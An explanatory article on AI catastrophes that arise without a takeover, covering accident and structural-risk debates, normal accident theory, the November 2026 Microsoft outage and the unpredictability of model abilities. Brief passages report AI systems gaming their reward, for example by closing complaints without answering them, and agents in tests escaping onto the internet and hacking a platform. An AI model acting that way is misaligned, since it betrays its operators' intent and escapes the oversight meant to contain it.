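# AI catastrophe without a takeover: accidents, fragile systems and unforeseen harms

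## What is an AI catastrophe without a takeover?

An AI catastrophe without a takeover is a very large-scale disaster that AI systems help cause without any of them trying to gain power over people. It happens when the systems fail, or when people set them up badly or connect them to too many other things, and the damage spreads further than anyone had planned for. The usual settings are banks, hospitals, power grids, computer networks and armies, because so much else depends on them.

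Suppose several thousand organisations, including hospital groups, card processors and a few grid operators, use the same AI model to manage their computer networks. The model renews security certificates, which machines use to identify one another, and revokes any that look forged. Its developer releases a new version that is better at almost everything but treats one date format as a sign of forgery. No test included the format, because nobody was using it. Seven weeks later a large certificate issuer adopts the format, and overnight the model revokes valid certificates in thousands of places. By morning nurses cannot open patient records, card terminals reject every payment, and grid engineers cannot log in to the software they use to reroute power. When repair crews consult an assistant built on the same model, it also misidentifies the certificates as forged.

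Nobody in this story attacked anything, and the model's only objective is to keep certificates in order. Whether the incident ends as a day of heavy financial losses or as a catastrophe depends on factors that have little to do with AI, such as how long the power stays off and whether the hospital wards kept paper records.

### The vocabulary

The model in the story is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it stopped being one long ago. The model is also an agent, which means it takes actions, such as running code or filling in forms, as well as answering questions. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) describes how agents work in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. An ordinary program gives a language model the goal and the current situation,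 prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, records the result and repeats the process. Millions of software developers use such agents every day to write and debug code.

Misuse is using AI to cause harm on purpose, as when someone made a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering. An accident is unintended harm from a system that fails or that people set up, connected or used wrongly. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone. Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes incentives and surroundings, with no single fault or culprit. For example, if AI made missile submarines easy to find, a country that relied on them would have reason to strike first in a crisis, even if every machine had worked as designed.

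Unlike the other terms, which describe harms, "misalignment" describes an AI system that pursues something other than what its makers intended. For example, a customer-service model that was rewarded in training for closing complaints might close them without answering them. Stories of AI takeover also usually start with misalignment. In these stories, AI systems gain lasting power over people by pursuing their own goals. No such takeover has happened, and the best-known example is the fictional Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

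Real events do not fit neatly into these categories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes an accident that produced a thoroughly misaligned model. While training the early language model GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers mistakenly changed a plus to a minus in the reward, so that training favoured the worst output over the best. The training ran while they slept, and afterwards they found that the model wrote fluent text that was as offensive as the process could make it.

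Catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death, or lasting damage to systems that societies depend on, with extinction as the extreme case. Numerical thresholds are of limited help. Grey and Segerie define a catastrophe as harm that affects about a tenth of the world's people but leaves recovery possible, and they keep "existential" for harm from which humanity never recovers. One of their examples is the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the world's population at the time. It meets their threshold only if "affected" includes people who fell ill and survived.

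### Where the idea came from

By 2019, most writing on AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out a great deal. Both labels direct attention to the last cause in a chain, either a malicious person (misuse) or a careless engineer (accident). Often the danger would be about as great if that person had behaved better, because others in the same position face the same pressures. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

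Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways of 1914 as a historical example. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and according to a well-known interpretation, this helped cause the First World War. Historians still dispute that interpretation, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example offers only limited support for their argument.

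Their other example is stronger. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed brittle machine vision. But better vision would have changed little, because investigators established that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

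An AI catastrophe without a takeover does not require a very intelligent machine. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, argued this in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* in March 2023. He wrote that much of the literature equates the risk from AI with the risk from superintelligence or from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. In the near term, he was more worried about "MAI risk" (the M stands for mediocre), which comes from unreliable systems that very many people use and that have more and more access to the world. He argued that the danger depends on a system's power, which is mostly a matter of access, and that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. As an example of where things were heading, he cited Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any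 software tool.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a formula from risk analysis, R = H × E × V. Risk is the probability of a hazard (in the story of the certificates, a date format), times the value of what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable that is. A model's intelligence mainly affects which hazards it can create. Wide deployment increases exposure whether or not the model is highly intelligent, and an organisation that scraps its manual fallback becomes more vulnerable.

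Marcus's evidence supports only part of the claim, though. Most of the harms in his essay are crimes that involve misusing mediocre AI, such as phishing, fraud, propaganda, and terrorism that might conceivably lead to nuclear war. Many of these examples come from a report by the European police agency Europol. Marcus offers little on accidents beyond his argument about access. "Mediocre" is a less accurate description of AI now, but that argument still largely holds, because people give a model that fails once in ten thousand tasks far more to do than one that fails once in ten, and they stop checking its work.

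Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, gave accidents a place of their own in a list of four sources of catastrophe:

| Source | What it covers | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People who use AI to cause large-scale devastation | Intentional |
| AI race | Competition that pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems | Structural |
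| Organisational risks | Accidents that grow out of complex AI systems and the organisations developing them | Accidental |
| Rogue AIs | Systems more intelligent than people, which people fail to control | Internal |

On organisational risk, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that disasters happen even without competitive pressure. The Soviet state ran both the Chernobyl reactor and the military laboratory at Sverdlovsk, which leaked anthrax in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, when the space race had largely died down. Engineers also understand reactors far better than anyone understands how a large AI model works internally. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems, and they conclude that organisations should focus on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes.

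*Challenger* is a weaker example than they suggest. The presidential commission that investigated the loss devoted a chapter of its report to the strain of NASA's launch schedule. NASA was not racing Moscow, but it was under pressure from inside the agency, much as Uber was from inside the company.

### Does "accident" let people off?

The vocabulary has been disputed. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), posted in January 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate, asked people to stop dividing existential risk ("x-risk") into accidents and misuse. The AI researcher David Krueger expects people to deploy any technology negligently by default if its harms can fall on outsiders, unless someone regulates it. In his view, calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better, including some who did know. He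 also rejects "misuse", because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger considers the large majority of existential risk from AI to be structural, like climate change.

Many of the replies were about the word "accident". John Wentworth wrote that it suggests a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, because that is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes cited President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. The commission had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu, however, reported that road safety specialists are giving up the word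 because it suggests that no one is at fault.

Shah also replied that the same complaint applies more strongly to "structural", which sounds even more as if nobody in particular had done wrong. This is probably the best point in the thread. Krueger agreed that it was a good point, but argued that people who hear "accident" conclude that developers need only be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push for less care. Krueger later added that the objection was to the dichotomy, not to either word, and Byrnes agreed. If two countries' AI systems fought a war and killed everyone in the crossfire, neither label would fit.

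Krueger's claim about proportions is hard to reconcile with a source that Krueger recommends. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, and they say it makes no sense to ask what share of the risk is structural. Bad incentives and bad judgement both contributed to the Uber crash, for example, and there is no way to work out how much of the death was due to each.

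A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post borrows a finer scale from law, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to accidents that nobody could have expected. Grey and Segerie similarly separate accidents, which happen despite reasonable precautions, from indifference. Their example of indifference is Ford, which they say knew that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision and calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall. By that test, the disabled brake looks more like indifference. The broad sense of "accident", harm that nobody intended, still has a practical advantage because people can use it before an inquiry has settled who was to blame.

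### What worried people fear, and what critics hear

Critics of AI hype usually describe the fear of AI catastrophe as a fear of takeover. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes a panic over "rogue synthetic minds". A column in the Mail & Guardian mocks "crude Terminator-style" scenarios and calls AI a normal technology. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that extinction is a fantasy that makes AI seem worth any investment and distracts from the damage it already does. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story the industry has imposed on everyone else.

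This is a fair account of the loudest voices. The pieces by Sinha, Seymour and Ball appeared in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Coxon then said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*, as CBS News reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause asked whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, as quoted in New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*.

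Many people who worry about AI do not focus on extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but he writes in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he does not expect extinction and had read the statement as ranking AI with those other dangers. Marcus signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023), and told an interviewer that he worried more about systems "we don't have very good control over" (Taipei Times, 2023). The historian Niall Ferguson, in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), expects AI to bring on the next great terrorist attack or financial crisis, a pandemic, or possibly a world war. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) argues that talk of extinction is a poor reason to dismiss AI risk, and cites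 a warning from the governor of the Bank of England about systemic risk to banks.

Some of the critics hold a version of the accident view. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) denies that the companies can build superintelligence, but calls OpenAI negligent for tests that summer in which its agents got out onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Newport predicts "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", which differs from Marcus's forecast mainly in scale. The charge of distraction is also much weaker against people who fear accidents, because some of the systems they worry about are already in use.

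### The main positions

- Coxon and Hubinger fear above all a superintelligence that people cannot control, and think it could kill everyone within about ten years.
- Some who share that fear hold that only a takeover could be truly catastrophic, because societies recover from everything else.
- Marcus holds that unreliable systems with wide access are dangerous enough, whether or not superintelligence arrives.
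- Hendrycks and colleagues count accidents as one of four sources of catastrophe and want action against all four.
- Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and Krueger more strongly, look for the danger in the incentives under which people build and deploy AI.
- Supporters of the accumulative hypothesis expect many smaller harms to reinforce one another until something essential gives way.
- People who regard AI as a normal technology expect familiar tools such as testing, regulation and liability to cope.
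- Newport expects real but limited damage from reckless experiments, and thinks the companies could avoid it.
- Seymour regards talk of extinction as salesmanship and wants attention on the harm that AI does now.

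## How does a small fault become a large disaster?

A small fault usually becomes a large disaster by combining with other small faults in a system whose links spread the damage faster than people can understand it. Charles Perrow, the sociologist whose work Hendrycks and colleagues draw on, built a theory around this in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. A normal accident, in Perrow's sense, may be rare, but the system's own complexity and tight links make it likely sooner or later, however carefully people run the system.

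### Perrow's theory

Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see directly. An assembly line has little of it. When one station stops, work piles up behind it and runs short ahead of it, and anyone on the floor can see why. In a chemical plant, two units that look unrelated on paper may share a cooling pipe, and the crew has to infer what is happening inside them from gauges. A leak in one unit and a sticking valve in the other may each be harmless alone but together cause a failure that no manual describes. Testing cannot cover every combination, because 100 parts already make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

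Tight coupling means that one event sets off the next with little slack between them. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of automation in nuclear forces, counts time, visibility and the opportunity for people to step in as slack. A university has plenty of slack, since a department can move a class to next week if the lecturer falls ill. A chemical plant has little slack, because a reaction continues whether or not the crew has worked out what is wrong with it.

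Organisations can usually cope with one of these properties. A university is complex, but its problems develop slowly enough for someone to sort them out. A dam can fail within minutes, but engineers know roughly how dams fail and can prepare. When a system has both properties, the people in charge don't understand the fault and have no time to investigate it.

Perrow thought that management could not fully solve this, because complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. People on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise when a system is complex, but they need drilled responses under central control when it is tightly coupled, since one person's improvisation may wreck what another is doing. Redesign involves a similar trade-off. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex,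 and centralising it has the reverse effect.

A safety device, such as an alarm or a backup pump, can itself contribute to an accident, because it is one more part that can break or interact with the others. In 1966 the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan suffered a partial meltdown after a metal plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The reactor's designers had added the plate at a late stage as a safety measure. The political scientist Scott Sagan later pointed out two further problems with backups. People check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking too, and managers may use the extra safety margin to run the system harder. Safety devices can still be useful, but some add much more complexity than others; an automatic system that senses trouble and acts on it may add a lot, while a thicker wall adds almost none.

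Three Mile Island was Perrow's model case. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped, the reactor shut itself down as designed, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another gauge suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. Each fault was minor, and the crew's decisions made sense given what the instruments showed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) adds that staff had handled small anomalies at the plant with improvised workarounds for years, so the design was probably not the only cause.

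### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 millions of people lost access to their Microsoft Outlook email, and many also lost Teams and other parts of Microsoft 365. Within about an hour users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*). The disruption lasted nearly 24 hours. Microsoft did not name AI as a cause, and *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* (Lacsina) reports that the company ruled out both a cyberattack and AI agents. The outage is still a useful case because Microsoft has described it step by step, and the same steps could follow a fault in an AI system.

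The trouble began in July, when Microsoft updated its gateway servers, which receive users' requests and pass them on to services such as email. The update fixed an earlier problem but contained a latent fault, a defect that has no effect until particular conditions occur. Under heavy load, many processes on a server would compete for a resource that only one could use at a time. The resulting queue exhausted the server's processor and memory.

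Microsoft's testing missed the defect because the company had run its load tests on weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones, which have more processor cores. Spiker notes that the mix of traffic in the test labs also differed from the real mix. So the update passed and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Even very expensive systems can contain faults like this. In 2007, eight American F-22 fighter jets lost their navigation and some of their communications as they crossed the international date line, because of a previously undetected software error.

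Three fairly ordinary conditions then coincided:

- Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's server capacity was out of service. The preliminary report blamed an unrelated issue from the day before, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version, attributes the shortfall to planned maintenance.
- Teams had run into a problem about 15 hours earlier and had switched to the gateway that also carries email. Microsoft keeps two separate gateways so that a service can do this.
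- North American traffic reached its daily peak.

Microsoft says the gateway would have coped with all three together without the defect. Instead, servers began to stall. Software automatically sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then stalled too. In under two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. Microsoft had divided its infrastructure into separate units in different regions, but another fault let the failure spread between them, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

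The engineers also struggled to work out what was happening, much as Perrow would have predicted. They needed about three hours from the first high-priority alert to establish that total traffic had not risen, and that the working servers were overloaded because so many others had dropped out. Restarting servers helped only briefly because the waiting requests overwhelmed them again. The usual tools for undoing a change were of little use against one made months before. Engineers eventually had to write a new update that put the old code back, as Constantin recounts in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026).

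### A worked example of a cascade

A cascade is a failure that puts extra load on other parts or damages them, so that they fail in turn. To see how one starts, suppose, using invented figures, that 100 servers share 100 units of traffic equally and that any server fails if it has to carry more than 1.25 units.

| Situation | Working servers | Traffic | Load on each server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
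| 10% more traffic | 100 | 110 | 1.10 |
| 14 servers removed | 86 | 100 | 1.16 |
| Both at once | 86 | 110 | 1.28 (the first servers fail) |
| 5 more servers lost | 81 | 110 | 1.36 |
| 80 servers lost in all | 20 | 110 | 5.50 |

The system can handle the extra traffic or the missing servers, but not both at once. It needs 88 servers to carry 110 units, and it has 86. A shortfall of two takes down nearly all the servers, because each failure adds to the load on the rest.

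If the system had refused about 2 per cent of requests at the start, the 86 servers could have carried the rest. Once five more have failed, it must refuse 8 per cent, and with 20 servers left it must refuse 77 per cent. Stopping a cascade therefore requires refusing few requests in the first few minutes and far more after that. In these terms, the July defect lowered the load at which a server fails. If each server could really have carried 1.5 units, the combined load of 1.28 would have gone unnoticed.

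Coincidences like this are also less rare than they seem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that maintenance removes capacity on one day in 20 and diverted traffic arrives on one day in 100. If the two events are independent, they coincide on one day in 2,000, or about once every five and a half years. A company that runs 50 such systems should expect one of these coincidences about every 40 days. Often the two events are not independent, because one problem can trigger both.

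The outage also affected a hotel pool in Brühl, Germany. An automatic system put too much chlorine into the water, and the warning email never arrived. Wilkins (2026), citing the German broadcaster WDR, reports in *Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned* that fifteen guests were injured and four of them went to hospital. Microsoft had nothing to do with the dosing fault, but the hotel relied on an office email service for a safety warning, probably without thinking of it as safety equipment. No test that Microsoft could have run on its servers would have revealed that dependence.

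### Can good organisations prevent normal accidents?

Perrow's critics asked why, if such accidents are so hard to avoid, some organisations run dangerous systems for years with so few of them. To find out, researchers at Berkeley, including the political scientist Todd La Porte, studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. Their answer, which became known as high-reliability theory, is that certain habits keep dangerous systems safe, such as treating small errors as warnings, training constantly, and letting the person who knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank.

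In a well-known story from this research, a sailor on the American carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched the deck. The next day they held a ceremony to commend the sailor. Carrier crews also resolve Perrow's dilemma about management, at least partly, by following a strict hierarchy in routine work and relaxing it when something goes wrong.

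The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that, in high-risk uses of AI, the people and the AI system together have to function as a high-reliability organisation. This standard is demanding because carrier crews become reliable by repeating the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, whereas a company may replace the model behind its agents several times a year.

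Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in the 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, using the history of American nuclear weapons. This looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident. Sagan searched military records for near misses and found many. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

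In another of Sagan's cases, the air force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland as a safety measure, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar or its communications had merely failed. In January 1968 a B-52 on this duty crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear blast. If there had been one, it could have destroyed the radar and looked very much like a Soviet attack.

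Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had never promised perfect safety, and the near misses are consistent with both views. The alarm in Wisconsin failed in a way nobody had foreseen, but an alert officer stopped the planes. Sagan's evidence counts more strongly against the idea that organisations reliably learn from such events, because the military often played them down or kept them secret.

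Normal accident theory gives no way to measure complexity or coupling, a weakness its supporters sometimes skip over. If a risky system has not yet had an accident, they can always say that it will. Perrow himself applied the label sparingly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that he blamed Bhopal, *Challenger* and Chernobyl on serious management failures and did not consider them inevitable results of the technology. Bhopal, a gas leak at an Indian pesticide plant in 1984, killed thousands of people. So some of the worst industrial disasters on record are not normal accidents by the theory's own standard, including two that Hendrycks and colleagues use to make their case.

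The Microsoft outage partly supports both views. Several faults interacted in a way that the engineers could not at first understand, which fits Perrow's account. But load tests on the company's newer servers might well have exposed the defect. Individual servers had also been failing in some regions for hours before the main collapse, and a high-reliability organisation is supposed to act on such warning signs.

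### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, criticises both theories. Her approach, systems safety, starts from the observation that reliability and safety are different, and that an accident can happen even when every part does its job. The usual example is NASA's *Mars Polar Lander*, lost in December 1999. The most likely explanation is that the jolt of the legs unfolding produced a brief signal in the landing sensors, which engineers knew could happen. The software, following its instructions, would then have treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

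On this view, safety engineering aims to keep the whole system within safe limits, and making each part more dependable is only one way to do that. In the older method, failure mode and effects analysis, engineers go through a design part by part and work out how each could break. In Leveson's method, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses alongside it, they look for control actions that would be unsafe. In the certificate story, the control action is "revoke". It is unsafe if the certificate is valid, and far more so if the model does it thousands of times in a night. An engineer could see that and limit revocations per hour without foreseeing that the model would misread a date format. This makes the method attractive for AI, since nobody can list every way a large model might go wrong.

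*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this tradition to AI. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's accuracy, and the title echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry.) It argues that AI developers keep measuring properties of the model, such as benchmark scores, resistance to odd inputs and even "alignment", although safety is a property of the whole arrangement of software, people, incentives and rules in which the model operates.

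One example is a model that American health-care providers used to pick out patients who needed extra care. It used past spending to estimate how ill people were. The model did what its developers had specified, but less was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were. Another example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new control system had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version worked differently in important ways, pilots did not know this, and two crashes killed 346 people. A company that moves a well-tested model from a help desk to a hospital could make the same mistake.

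Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually knew of the hazard behind a great disaster but did not act on it, for social, political or economic reasons. Three Mile Island partly supports this view. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but the warning never reached the crew in Pennsylvania. Kroll and colleagues also object to talk of existential risk from AI, which they think draws attention away from real systems. Their argument gives strong reason to worry about accidents, but it doesn't support expecting one to end the world.

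### Which uses of AI are complex and tightly coupled?

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that AI, including narrow systems built for a single task, is prone to normal accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists the reasons: the systems are complex and opaque, they interact at great speed, their designers have goals besides safety, and developers are racing one another. Opacity and speed correspond closely to Perrow's two conditions. Competing goals and races would make a simple machine dangerous too, so they fit better with the structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe.

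Maas's argument does not apply to every use of AI. The table lists Perrow's examples alongside uses of AI that seem to belong with them.

| Type of system | Perrow's example | A comparable use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, loosely coupled | Post office | Transcribing interviews that an editor then reads |
| Simple, tightly coupled | Dam | A camera system that stops a factory press when it detects a hand |
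| Complex, loosely coupled | University | A coding agent whose changes wait for a person's approval |
| Complex, tightly coupled | Nuclear power plant | Agents that reconfigure a power grid or a live computer network on their own |

Automated trading and missile warning also belong in the last row. The same frontier model could do the work in three, and perhaps all four, of the rows, so we cannot tell how dangerous a model's failures will be just from how good it is.

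People have more control over coupling than over complexity. Nobody can yet make a large model simple enough for an operator to follow, but anyone who deploys one can decide whether its actions take effect at once. In the story of the certificates, a rule that held mass revocations for a day would have led to a puzzling queue of requests instead of a disaster. But slack costs money and looks wasteful while everything works, and it can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. For example, a coding agent moves from the third row to the fourth when its reviewer, after a thousand good changes, starts approving them unread.

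AI might also make some systems easier to manage. An agent that can read the logs of thousands of servers at once might have worked out in minutes what took Microsoft's engineers three hours, an advantage that critics of AI tend to leave out. But an agent that can also restart servers and redirect traffic is the kind of active safety device that worried Perrow. If it misreads the situation, it will do so when people are least able to check it.

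Complexity and tight coupling make it easier for a failure to spread, but they are a poor guide to how many people it will hurt. Perrow was interested in systems that also had the potential for catastrophe, such as reactors and nuclear weapons. Microsoft's gateway had far less of that potential, and its engineers could repair the damage with an update, which isn't possible after a reactor meltdown. Most complex, tightly coupled uses of AI are probably closer to the gateway. The exceptions are systems that control dangerous physical equipment and systems that hospitals, waterworks or power stations can't do without for more than a few days.

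## Why can developers not say in advance what a new model will do?

Developers can forecast a new model's average error quite accurately, but not which tasks it will be able to do or how it will behave in situations they didn't test. In the story of the certificates, the developer could have estimated the new version's overall quality before training finished, but that estimate would not have revealed the problem with the date format.

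### What developers can predict

A language model learns by guessing the next word, or part of a word, in enormous amounts of text. Researchers call its average error the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase. OpenAI later accurately forecast the loss of GPT-4 from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

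But the loss is an average over billions of words, and few of them depend on whether the model can, say, multiply or find a security hole in a program. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gives an example of what such trends can fail to predict. In a test called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, whatever the result. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, so anyone who extended the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it got nearly every question right.

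### The dispute over sudden abilities

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described this mixture in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). In one of their examples, adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. The researchers worried about this combination because the smooth curve gives companies a reason to build larger models, while the jumps make the consequences hard to foresee.

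Later that year Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps usually come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer takes k independent steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and it earns a mark only if every step is right. Its chance of a mark is then p to the power k.

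| Chance of getting each step right | Whole answer right, 10 steps | Whole answer right, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% | practically 0 |
| 0.80 | 11% | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

When a model's accuracy on each step rises slightly, from 90 to 99 per cent, the share of ten-step answers it gets entirely right jumps from 35 to 90 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models credit for partly correct sums, arithmetic scores rose gradually instead of jumping. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests involved two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They made ordinary image models show "emergent" jumps by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

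Wei and colleagues had themselves mentioned that scoring might explain some of the jumps. The reply went much further, and its explanation of the graphs is mostly convincing. It is less reassuring for people who use the models, because a bank can't use a ten-digit account number with one wrong digit. Small errors in a forecast of p also cause large errors in predicted success on long tasks. Over 100 steps, a p of 0.98 gives a 13 per cent chance of success, while 0.99 gives 37 per cent.

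Later work has found some order, though not enough to settle the matter:

- Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models perform no better than chance until their loss falls below a certain level, even under smooth scoring rules.
- Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) compared about 100 public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow S-shaped curves, which researchers can forecast from weaker models.
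- Schaeffer and another group of colleagues (2024) worked out why multiple-choice scores are so hard to forecast. They depend on how much probability a model gives to each particular wrong answer, as well as to the right one.
- Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed the expected trend in only 39 per cent of cases.

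These methods all need a task that someone has already thought of and knows how to score. Some abilities go unnoticed even in models that are already in use. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised one OpenAI model's score from 18 to 79 per cent, with no change to the model itself. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 remark by Anthropic researchers that creators and users "routinely discover" capabilities of large models years after training.

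### How fast do abilities grow?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to models, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the longest horizon was about 50 minutes and had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

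At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of the tasks that models can do grows about tenfold in a year. A model under safety review stays the same, but by the end of a six-month review, the newest models can do tasks about three times as long as when it began. A hospital that lets agents work unattended because they can complete only short tasks on their own would have to revisit that decision several times a year.

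The trend itself looks fairly solid. When the blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. In the version of the test that METR (2026) released in January, people had done only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates. In March METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut some recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was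 much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

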